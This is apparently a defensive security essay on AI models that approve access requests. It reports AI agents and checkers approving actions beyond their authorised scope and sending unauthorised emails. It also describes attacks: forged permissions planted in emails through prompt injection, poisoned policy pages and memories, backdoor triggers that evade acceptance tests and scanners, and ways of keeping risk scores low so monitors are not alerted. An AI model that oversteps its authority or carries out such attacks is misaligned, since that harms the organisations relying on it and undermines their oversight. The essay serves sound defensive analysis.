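Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this weakness on an AI email assistant in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. The user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. In 150 scenarios, ordinary emails that asked for a reply or claimed some authority caused the assistant to send an email only once (0.67 per cent).

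They then had another AI model write the emails and revise them after each failure, with three separate runs of up to 15 tries for each scenario. The emails succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7 per cent). The most common method was inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had identified the original emails as suspicious but treated the invented permission as the user's own words.

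The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model had read the assistant's instructions, which an outsider usually couldn't. An approver might also be more careful with an administrator password than an assistant is with a routine reply. Still, a forged approval inside a ticket closely resembles what worked in these emails.

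Common defences against injection helped little in related tests. Two of Meta's filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating emails that claimed authority from similar emails that didn't, where guessing scores 0.5. A version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies to 88.2 per cent of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0 per cent for the original model.

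Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models cannot completely solve this problem. In the running example, suppose there are two possible situations. In one, the backup failed and the head of IT approved the repair. In the other, an attacker forged a ticket that reads exactly the same, and the model has no way to check it. The model sees the same text in both, so it must approve with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly approves the forged one with probability p, so

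chance of a wrong refusal + chance of a wrong approval = (1 − p) + p = 1

Making the model more cautious only exchanges one error for the other. The proof doesn't apply once the model can check something that differs between the two situations, such as a signed approval from the head of IT. A human approver who saw only the ticket would have the same difficulty, so the proof supports giving the model better evidence more than abandoning AI approvers.

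Resistance to injected instructions and caution about false claims don't always improve together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, even though Mythos 5.1 had a record result for resisting injection.

A model can also treat genuine permission for one task as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models messages that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised email to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the instructions stated that outside communication needed separate permission, the rates fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A company could write a similar condition for its approver, so that a ticket about a failed backup justifies access only to the backup server.

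### False text in a document store

A forged ticket usually affects the requests that cite it, while false text in a policy store can affect every request on the same subject, so the false text counts as poisoning in the wider sense used here.

Suppose the company keeps 2,000 pages of internal policy, and the approver retrieves the three that best match each request. An attacker who can edit the wiki adds a page about emergency backup repairs that relaxes the usual rules. The page makes up 0.05 per cent of the store, but it is a third of what the model reads when the contractor asks for the password. The model never retrieves it for unrelated requests.

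Phantom, the attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, can work with a single planted document because genuine pages don't reduce its effect much unless they match the request better. Filtering out instructions wouldn't help either, because a policy page is supposed to contain instructions for the approver. The company has to know who wrote the page and whether they had the authority to set policy.

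### False memories

Some AI agents write notes and use them in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes how false text gets into these notes. The agent reads a poisoned document during a task, and the document's text becomes part of the session record. When the session ends, the memory system updates its notes from that record, so the attacker never needs direct access to the memory. The next session starts by retrieving notes that seem relevant, which can include the false text.

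Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage separately. They planted passages in realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In 200 of the tests, the false memory was meant to change an action the assistant would take later.

When the models managed their own memory, they stored between 6.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97.0 per cent (GPT-5.4) of these false memories. The newer GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent. In later sessions on a related subject, a separate memory manager retrieved a planted memory at least 94 per cent of the time. With the memory in its context, a model acted as the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of cases.

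The complete attack, from document to later action, succeeded 3 to 66 per cent of the time on related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5 per cent of the time on unrelated ones. An approver would therefore be most likely to use a false note about the backup team when somebody from that team made a request, which is when the attacker would want it to.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and it planted the false memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result shows that the weakness exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

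Telling models not to form memories from outside documents helped some much more than others. The best version of this instruction cut the storage rate for actions to 2.5 per cent on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, but an attack adapted to that defence raised it to 37.5 per cent. The rate stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Other estimates vary with the agent's design and the test. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found an average success rate of about 50 per cent across two agents, with higher rates for agents that read and wrote memory more freely. An earlier attack reportedly planted false records more than 95 per cent of the time using only ordinary queries, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that it was tested mainly under idealised conditions. In a busy approver's memory, a false note would have to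 compete with many genuine notes about the same teams and secrets.

An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need any of these methods. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its long-term memory in ordinary files. In one test, they assumed an attacker had taken over the messaging account the owner used to give the agent orders. The attacker could then edit or delete the agent's memory directly. If an access approver worked this way, anyone who stole its administrator's messaging account could write the false note about the backup team themselves.

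## Why tests, monitoring and human reviewers can miss the corruption

Models that decide access requests make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. If a company finds that its model released a domain administrator password to the wrong person, it can't tell from that one decision whether somebody poisoned the model. It first needs to know how often a clean model gets such requests wrong.

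### How often clean models make mistakes

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 307 smartphone users, who made 14,682 decisions about whether to give apps access to things like the camera or contacts. Across 111 tasks, six models agreed with the majority of users 75 to 86 per cent of the time.

The majority can be wrong, so the researchers also identified six requests that an app had no good reason to make. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Most users refused four. Some models approved a request because it sounded plausible, such as when a booking app asked for the phone's location.

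Groschupp and colleagues let GPT-4o approve a request only when it was completely confident, and it then never allowed anything the user had refused. However, it left 36 per cent of decisions to the user, and in 30 per cent of the decisions it did make, it refused something the user would have allowed. A high confidence threshold is also little help against poisoning, because a backdoor can make a model very confident in the wrong answer.

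*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) gave models a user's role, a written access policy and a database question, which they were to answer only if the policy allowed it. In one design, GPT-4o-mini wrote the query and a second copy checked it against the policy. The reported rate of false permits rose from 5.5 per cent with short policies (about 2,700 characters) to 33 per cent with long ones (about 22,700). For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, it rose from 8 to 40 per cent.

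These rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. With long policies, the two-copy design reportedly caught 97.4 per cent of the queries it should have refused, which would leave at most 2.6 per cent wrongly permitted. One of the two measures is probably mislabelled. Even so, the combined score for refusals fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so longer policies did make the models less reliable.

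LLMAC, the homework-system model, had a much lower error rate of 1.5 per cent. All its errors involved one of the seven actions, replacing a piece of homework, for which Zisad and Hasan measured 92.1 per cent accuracy. A company that looked only at the overall error rate would miss that weakness. Zisad and Hasan left attacks such as prompt injection for future work.

### How close these tasks are to administrator requests

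Phone permissions are a fairly distant comparison because they depend partly on personal taste and language models have a lot of information about popular apps. Groschupp and colleagues warn that models may have much less information about a company's internal systems. They also assumed that apps would not be designed to trick the model.

Database queries are a closer comparison, because a written policy determines the right answer. But in the running example, the hard question is whether the backup really failed, which can't be established from any policy.

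*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far. The study covered three coding agents, each with a checker, a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The 128 tasks were ordinary administrative work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets, and the checker let the agent delete files that belonged to someone else.

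In the original tasks, the checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
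|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most of the original errors came from missing rules, since 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier results. The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague, so the original error rates don't predict how well an approver with a clear policy would perform. Stronger models didn't fix the problem. Codex's usual checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions, and a stronger one missed 82.

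Stating the scope didn't remove every error either. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A company could avoid this by having the checker refuse any action that lacks authorisation, whatever its risk.

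*SudoBench* (2026) also tests models that lack information about authority, by pairing an authorised request with an unauthorised one that looks identical without that information. Models carried out both requests in 55.2 per cent of pairs and neither in 34.4 per cent. In one group of tasks, someone tries to misuse a program that has more rights than they do. Telling the models what each session was allowed to do raised their success on these tasks from 4.9 to 51.8 per cent.

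### Separating a mistake from a backdoor

Repeating the request is an easy first check, because a reliable backdoor would produce the same wrong answer almost every time, while clean language models often give inconsistent answers. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker the same 24 forbidden actions three times, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

But consistent errors don't prove poisoning. Nobody had poisoned Codex's checker, yet it approved 77 or 78 of the 84 forbidden actions in each of two rounds. So the investigator should also change one detail of a request at a time. If the poisoned classifier in the earlier example approves the facilities employee's request for 47 minutes but refuses it for 46 or 48, the investigator has good reason to inspect the training records for 47-minute grants.

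### Why an acceptance test misses a backdoor

Companies usually test a model on a random sample of requests before they start using it. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 genuine requests and the test contains 2,000. The chance that the test contains no trigger at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 82 per cent of such tests couldn't detect the backdoor, however carefully the company marked the answers. The company would need to test about 30,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. Even then, the resulting error would look like an ordinary mistake.

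The real odds are probably worse, because the attacker chooses the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that no honest employee would type, it won't appear in genuine requests, however large the sample.

### Planted requests and older models

A company can do better by planting requests that clearly break the policy, such as a facilities employee asking for a domain administrator password, and treating any approval as a failure. A request planted in the live system should point to a dummy password, so that a wrong approval doesn't expose a real one.

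If the model refuses all of 300 planted requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the model would wrongly approve no more than about 1 per cent of similar requests. If none of the 300 contained the trigger, the result is no evidence of how the model would handle requests that do.

Testers can try every combination of inputs if a classifier reads a few fixed fields. Twelve departments and every duration from 1 to 240 minutes give 2,880 requests, including the facilities request for 47 minutes. Adding the 24 hours of the day brings the total to 69,120, which takes about two hours to test at a tenth of a second each.

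This doesn't work for free text. If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 400 million possible pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 15 months. Most language models would need longer for each pair.

A company can check for corruption without guessing the trigger by comparing the model with a copy saved before the last retraining. It gives both versions every live request, because an attacker's request must contain the trigger, which random tests may never include. If the old version refuses a request that the new one approves, the system can hold the request for a person to check.

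Suppose the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of 10,000 requests, and in half of those cases only the new version approves. People then have 50 requests to examine. Many disagreements will be harmless, because the company retrained the model to change some of its answers. The comparison fails if the attacker poisoned the old version too, which is likely when the false records built up over 20 months. A company could keep several older versions, but the oldest will produce the most harmless disagreements.

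### Scanning language models for backdoors

Researchers have recently made progress in finding backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the suspect model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. It then tests each fragment for signs of a backdoor, such as a sharp fall in the randomness of the model's output.

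Microsoft also found that part of a trigger can often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. That would make the search in the previous example much easier, because testing 20,000 single words takes about half an hour.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

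The scanner works best on short, fixed outputs, such as an approver's verdict. But a clean approver also gives short, nearly certain answers to many requests, so a fall in randomness might be a weaker sign of poisoning here.

The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers let the model generate text freely 512 times to see whether it would reveal its poisoned examples, and only one output was related to the backdoor.

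Another approach compares the suspect model with the public model it came from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built five backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, plus variants designed to avoid detection. One version mentions whales whenever its input contains a trigger. Their best method subtracts the original model's parameters from the suspect's, finds the directions in which the model changed most, and translates these into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour.

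An attacker who knows that auditors compare parameters can rearrange the model's internal units, which hides the backdoor without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing the model's outputs or internal activity with the original's still works against this, but an attacker can defeat that by training the model to behave exactly like the original whenever the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both tricks, so a careful auditor would use at least two.

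Results for an approver model would also be harder to interpret. "Whale" stands out in a general assistant, but fine-tuning any model to judge access requests would probably make words like "approve" prominent. Similarly, when Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers, the trigger ranked as highly in a clean control model, which had been trained on it with normal answers, as in the backdoored model. Testers would have to submit each suspicious word in a request and see whether the decision changes.

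The contrast between ordinary and adaptive attackers is even starker in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which tests a method that reads only a model's parameters, without running it. The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Against an attacker who avoided the layers it scans and filled them with noise, it found 0 of 16, and the noise didn't weaken the backdoor.

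A defender can watch the model's internal activity for the moment when the backdoor activates, instead of looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a detector that almost perfectly separated these moments from normal behaviour in deliberately backdoored test models. Nobody has shown that this works on a model that approves access requests.

All these methods need access to the model itself. A customer of Delinea's Iris Approver can't scan the OpenAI model behind it and has to rely on the companies that run it. Scanning a language model also doesn't reveal false notes in its memory, forged policy pages or a shifted baseline, because none of these are in its parameters.

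### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring live decisions could catch corruption that tests missed, but bad grants are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a company approves 10,000 access requests a month, 5 of which are bad grants. If its monitor detects 90 per cent of bad grants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms a month and catch four or five bad grants.

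real alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 4.5 of about 104 alerts are real, or roughly one in 23. If each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, the team spends about 35 hours a month on them.

| Version of the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Monitor detects every bad grant | 5 | 100 | 5% |
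| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Monitor covers only the 500 most powerful grants, including all 5 bad ones | 4.5 | 5 | 48% |
| Poisoned baseline reduces detection to 20% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, whereas better detection has little effect on it. The company can get most of the benefit by monitoring the grants that could do the most damage, provided it chooses them by the rights they give and not by the model's own risk score.

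The last row has 101 alerts instead of 104, so a security team that watched only the total would not notice that its monitor had stopped catching most bad grants. Planting bad activity would reveal the failure, because the team would know how many alerts that activity should produce.

Timing matters as well. If the company grants access first and investigates later, a two-hour grant may expire before anyone opens the alert.

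### How a recommendation changes a reviewer's judgement

In recommend mode, a human approver can refuse a poisoned model's recommendation, but this protection depends on the approver judging independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict measure of it, which is how often people who were right at first change their minds after seeing wrong advice from the machine.

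In the phone study, Groschupp and colleagues also showed users some of the model's decisions with its reasons. In 220 cases, the user had refused a request that the model allowed, and users agreed with the model in 27 per cent of these cases after reading its explanation. They accepted stricter advice more often, agreeing in about 60 per cent of the cases where they had allowed access and the model had refused. The researchers couldn't tell how often the model was right and how often it was merely persuasive.

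The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval systems also make refusing a request more work than accepting it, because an approver can accept with one click but has to explain a refusal.

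To illustrate how much the order of work could matter, suppose a poisoned model recommends approving 100 bad requests, and a reviewer working alone would refuse 70 of them.

| How the reviewer works | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without seeing the recommendation | 70 | 30 |
| Decides first, then sees "approve" and changes 27% of refusals | 51 | 49 |
| Sees "approve" first and accepts it unchecked half the time | 35 | 65 |

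The 27 per cent comes from the phone study, and the other rates are invented. In the third row, the reviewer checks only half the requests and refuses 70 per cent of those. All three cases have a human approver, but the approver in the third approves more than twice as many bad requests as the one in the first. A company could record the reviewer's first answer before showing them the model's, and send any disagreement to a second approver.

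The human reviewer matters more when the model is poisoned. If a clean model wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad requests and an independent reviewer misses 30 per cent, 3 per cent get past both. If a backdoor makes the model approve all of the attacker's requests, the reviewer is the only check on them, and 30 per cent get through.

### Evidence that reviewers resist bad advice

Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs, and the studies that did find it in such experts reported much weaker effects. An experienced administrator who would have to deal with the consequences of wrongly granted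 access may be more careful than a paid online participant.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security. Each participant reviewed 160 access rights in a fictional marketing department, half of them excessive. The system had already selected "accept" for every right for one group, "reject" for another, and nothing for the third.

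Preselecting "accept" made almost no difference to the quality of decisions. Participants who saw "accept" preselected kept 58.7 per cent of the rights, compared with 57.8 per cent in the neutral group. In both groups, about 21 per cent of the rights they kept were excessive. The "accept" group took 19 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the neutral group. Only two of the 102 participants appeared to leave every default unchanged.

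This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had a one-page guide containing the right answers, and half the rights they saw were excessive, so they had good reason to be alert. An approver who sees five bad requests in 10,000 has far less reason to expect one. A default that is the same for every item is also easier to ignore than a model's verdict and reasons for a particular request.

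### Approval as a habit

Real access reviews look much worse. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study in which one organisation's reviewers revoked only 1.2 per cent of the rights they checked. Baumer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists, who estimated that 22.8 per cent of access rights in medium and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate held for the organisation in the case study, its reviewers removed at most about one in 19 excessive rights. However, the two figures come from different sources, and reviewing existing rights differs from approving new requests.

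People who supervise AI agents show similar habits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered permission prompts approved 96 of the 238 actions (40 per cent) that went beyond the agent's task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do.

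Habitual approvals also make poor training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that a system should not treat them as evidence of what the user wants in future. An access classifier trained on past approvals makes this mistake. If reviewers accept whatever a poisoned model recommends and the company later trains on their decisions, the model's bad grants enter the training data as apparently genuine human approvals.

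### Better explanations and fewer cases

One proposed fix is to give reviewers fewer items and more context, as NHI Mgmt Group, an industry organisation that specialises in machine identities, argued in May 2026. Its analysis draws on a blog post by a company that has an interest in promoting AI access reviews, but the advice is reasonable.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers some experimental support. It compared a log of an agent's actions with a screen that presented the same evidence in terms of consequences. People who used the screen understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. For the contractor's request, such a screen might show that the password gives full control of every server in the domain, while the ticket concerns only two.

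A poisoned language model can write a plausible justification for granting access that should be refused, and the phone study suggests that some reviewers would accept it. It is safer to show reviewers facts taken directly from the monitoring system, the ticket and the staff record, and to show the model's explanation only after they have answered.

If reviewers checked only the 60 riskiest of the 600 monthly requests, they could spend 50 minutes on each instead of five without working any longer.

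But sending people fewer decisions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In the study of user-written policies, some participants set rules in advance so that only certain actions would produce a prompt. In the first 94 valid responses, this group's rate of blocking overreach was 25 percentage points lower than that of the group that relied on prompts alone. When an overreaching action reached a prompt, the group with rules approved it 67 per cent of the time. The rules may have sent harder cases to the prompts, so we can't conclude from the study that writing them made people careless.

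As with alerts, the company should choose the 60 requests to review by the power of the credential. If it chose them by the model's risk score, an attacker who had poisoned the model could keep a bad request among the 540 that nobody reads.

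## Limiting what a compromised model can grant

Tests and reviewers can miss a corrupted model, so a company also needs to know how much harm the model could do undetected. One way to find out is to assume that an attacker controls every answer the model gives, then work out which grants the PAM system would still issue.

### Requiring the policy and the model to agree

Suppose a company has a fixed policy, enforced outside the model, that lets a backup contractor use the backup server's password but not a domain administrator's. The PAM system could grant access only when both the policy and the model allow it, or it could let the model override the policy.

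| Contractor's request | Policy | Model | Result if both must agree | Result if the model can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server password | Allows | Approves | Granted | Granted |
| Backup server password | Allows | Refuses | Refused | Refused |
| Domain administrator password | Forbids | Approves | Refused | Granted |
| Domain administrator password | Forbids | Refuses | Refused | Refused |

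The results differ only when the policy forbids a request and the model approves it, which is exactly the case an attacker wants. If P is the set of grants the policy allows and M is the set the model approves, then

both must agree: grants = P ∩ M

model can override: grants = M

A hostile model can approve every request. If the model and the access policy must both approve a grant, the system still issues only grants that the policy permits. This limit holds however the attacker corrupted the model, so it also covers backdoors and false memories that nobody has thought to test for. It no longer applies if the model can override the policy.

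If access requires the model's agreement, a hostile model could refuse every request, including one for the backup server's password during a real failure. The company therefore needs people who can approve requests in the model's place, and the policy should apply to their approvals too.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends the same rule for tools that AI agents use. An agent should get only the access that both the user's own rights and a separate authorisation for the task allow.

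### How much the policy leaves open

Requiring the model and the policy to agree gives little protection if the policy allows nearly everything. Suppose the policy lets IT staff use any of 400 secrets for up to 8 hours each. A compromised model could then give an attacker with one IT account 400 × 8 = 3,200 secret-hours of access. Limiting the model to approving 40 low-risk secrets for up to 1 hour each would reduce this to 40 secret-hours.

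The attacker could request the same 40 secrets again when the hour ends. Eight one-hour rounds would total 320 secret-hours of access, so a short time limit works best with a limit on repeat requests.

A printer password also counts the same as a domain administrator password when access is measured in secret-hours. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest weights of 1 for the right to read, 3 for the right to write and 9 for the right to administer. If 300 of the 400 secrets allow only reading, 80 allow writing and 20 allow administration, their total weight is 300 + 240 + 180 = 720. Over 8 hours, that is 5,760 weighted secret-hours, compared with 40 for the low-risk secrets if they all allow only reading.

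These totals are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict losses. Parkinson and colleagues point out that limiting exposure doesn't limit harm, because someone can disclose data in seconds.

### Two traps in Delinea's settings

Delinea's instructions for Iris Approver show how easily a company could accidentally let the model decide alone. An administrator might set the model to recommend mode and list it beside a human approver in a single-step workflow. Delinea warns that if this workflow requires only one approval, the model's recommendation will count as the final decision. Requiring two approvals means that a person must also agree. The model's recommendation also becomes final if the last step of a workflow lists only the model.

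The other trap is the override described earlier, which approves low-risk users' requests for low-risk secrets without checking anything else. If the duration check had been limiting requests for the 40 low-risk secrets to one hour, and users can ask for eight, the override raises the possible exposure from 40 to 320 secret-hours. An attacker using a stolen account would also easily pass as a low-risk user if the account's earlier activity had been normal.

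Even without the override, the remaining checks aren't hard limits, because the model itself applies them. An attacker who controls the model's answers can bypass a check meant to deny contractors access.

The main limit on a compromised model is the choice of secrets it can act on. Iris Approver acts on a secret only if someone has assigned that secret a workflow that includes Iris Approver, so a company can exclude its most powerful secrets. Delinea offers a report of likely candidates, which lists secrets that already require access requests first and then sorts by the number of requests in the past 90 days. The report doesn't show how much access each secret gives. A frequently requested domain administrator password could therefore appear near the top, and an administrator who worked down the list would assign it to Iris Approver early.

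### Hard limits on the most powerful credentials

The safest hard limit applies to the credential, for example a rule that the vault never releases a domain administrator password on a model's approval alone. A rule about the requester, such as a ban on contractors, fails if somebody changes the contractor's staff record.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that risk scores must not replace fixed checks where a rule allows no exceptions. They would use a score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs further approval or closer logging. They did not test this proposed design, but the table above leads to the same conclusion.

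They also note that a check close to the model can use the whole context of the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the resource is harder to bypass but has less context. This suggests putting the hard limit in the vault itself, which can identify a request for a domain administrator password without the related ticket.

A hard limit doesn't stop an attacker from gaining the protected rights through a lesser credential. For instance, the account that backs up a domain controller can usually copy its disk, which holds the password data for the whole domain. The company has to find the credentials that lead to administrator control in this way and put them behind the same limit, though it will probably miss some.

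### Models that can only add checks

In Microsoft's preview, a high risk level can only add a security review. An attacker who kept the score low would avoid that review, but the request would still go to its usual approvers. At worst, the company would have the same process as before it switched the feature on.

Suppose the security reviewers and the usual approvers each miss 30 per cent of bad requests and work independently. Together they let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. If the attacker suppresses the security review, 30 per cent get through. If the company had relied on that review and replaced its usual approvers with automatic approval, every bad request would get through.

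A customer can also add a separate review based on Microsoft's insider-risk signals. A request that triggers both the identity-risk and insider-risk reviews goes to those reviewers in that order, then to the usual approvers. The attacker would have to keep both signals low to avoid both reviews.

A hostile model could also mark everyone as high risk. The security reviewers would then receive every request, and the system would refuse any they didn't answer in time. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically, so the volume of requests could help a bad one get through.

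### Two people for the highest rights

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised individuals to approve a chosen action. Under this control, two people other than the requester would have to approve a request for a domain administrator password.

Approval by a model and one person is not dual authorisation, because the person is the only check if the model is hostile. Two people who each miss 30 per cent of bad requests would let through 9 per cent if they worked independently. But if the second approver accepts the first one's approval unchecked half the time, the figure is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 19.5 per cent. Showing both approvers the same model recommendation would weaken their independence further.

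Approval by additional models is a poor substitute for human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests having several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions and requiring human approval as well for high-stakes ones. But several agents built on the same poisoned model could all respond to the same trigger, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an action is safe.

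Dual authorisation also fails if both people trust the same forged ticket, or if one attacker controls both accounts. It takes time as well, and NIST's catalogue doesn't require it when people must act immediately to protect public or environmental safety.

Separation of duties divides sensitive work so that no one person controls all of it. Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* describes a simple case, in which approvers can't approve their own requests. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* covers rules that restrict who can request access based on the access they already have. Such a rule could stop someone who manages backups from also getting permission to delete logs.

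A company that uses an AI approver should not let the same person request access and configure the model. In Delinea's product, the Platform Admin role includes permission to manage Iris Approver profiles. An administrator with that role who also requests secrets could add an override, make the request and then delete the override. Requiring a second person to approve profile changes would help, as long as they understand what the new text would allow.

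### Credentials that work for one task

A contractor who has to restart a failed backup on two servers may not need a domain administrator password. The system could instead issue a credential that permits only that task and expires soon afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate now recommends short-lived credentials over permanent ones for applications and automated workloads.

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) describe a broker they built to control how AI agents change cloud systems. An approval system first signs a certificate that names the operation, the target and the exact settings. The broker then checks the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It refuses the request if the certificate has expired, been revoked or already been used, or if the policy or the target has changed since the approval. If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary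 credential and carries out the operation. The agent never holds a permanent credential.

In tests of a working prototype, the broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. Within 5.2 seconds of approvals being revoked, the broker was rejecting all affected requests. It also blocked every attempt in nine sets of 1,000 tests, which covered reused certificates, requests that didn't match their certificates and a simulated loss of contact with the revocation service.

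The checks performed well, but He and Yu acknowledge that the broker will execute a malicious proposal if the approval system certifies it. A hostile model that could sign a certificate for a new administrator account would get the account. The guarantee also depends on the infrastructure refusing changes that bypass the broker.

Short lifetimes also give only limited protection. The Kubernetes credentials lasted 60 seconds, but the Amazon ones lasted 15 minutes, the shortest time Amazon allows. An attacker who takes five minutes per change could make three changes by hand in that time, and a script could make many more. Restricting the credential to one operation is therefore more important than giving it a short lifetime.

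### How well a model can choose the permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used a small language model to decide which permissions a task needs. The dataset contained 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and 600 invented office tasks from six departments. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, so an agent holding all 15 scored 31.

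Fixed limits for each department reduced that score by 27.9 per cent on average. Adding the model, which read each task's description and picked the permissions it needed, raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent. This combination is the "both must agree" design, in which the department's limits and the model must both allow a permission.

If an attacker controls the model, it can approve everything the department's limits allow, and the reduction falls back to 27.9 per cent. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks and notes that the model would grant too much if someone poisoned the task description. A company planning for a hostile model should therefore use the lower figure.

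Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations. One stopped agents in most departments from both reading a database and sending requests to websites, because the combination would let them copy data out. The rules changed nothing while the model was working, but when it was bypassed they reduced what agents in three departments could do by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent and made no difference in the other three. When departments are weighted by their number of tasks, the limits and rules together remove about 33 per cent of the original score.

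| What is working | Reduction in risk-weighted permissions |
|---|---|
| Department limits and an honest model | 84.4% |
| Department limits and combination rules, with the model bypassed | About 33% |
| Department limits alone | 27.9% |

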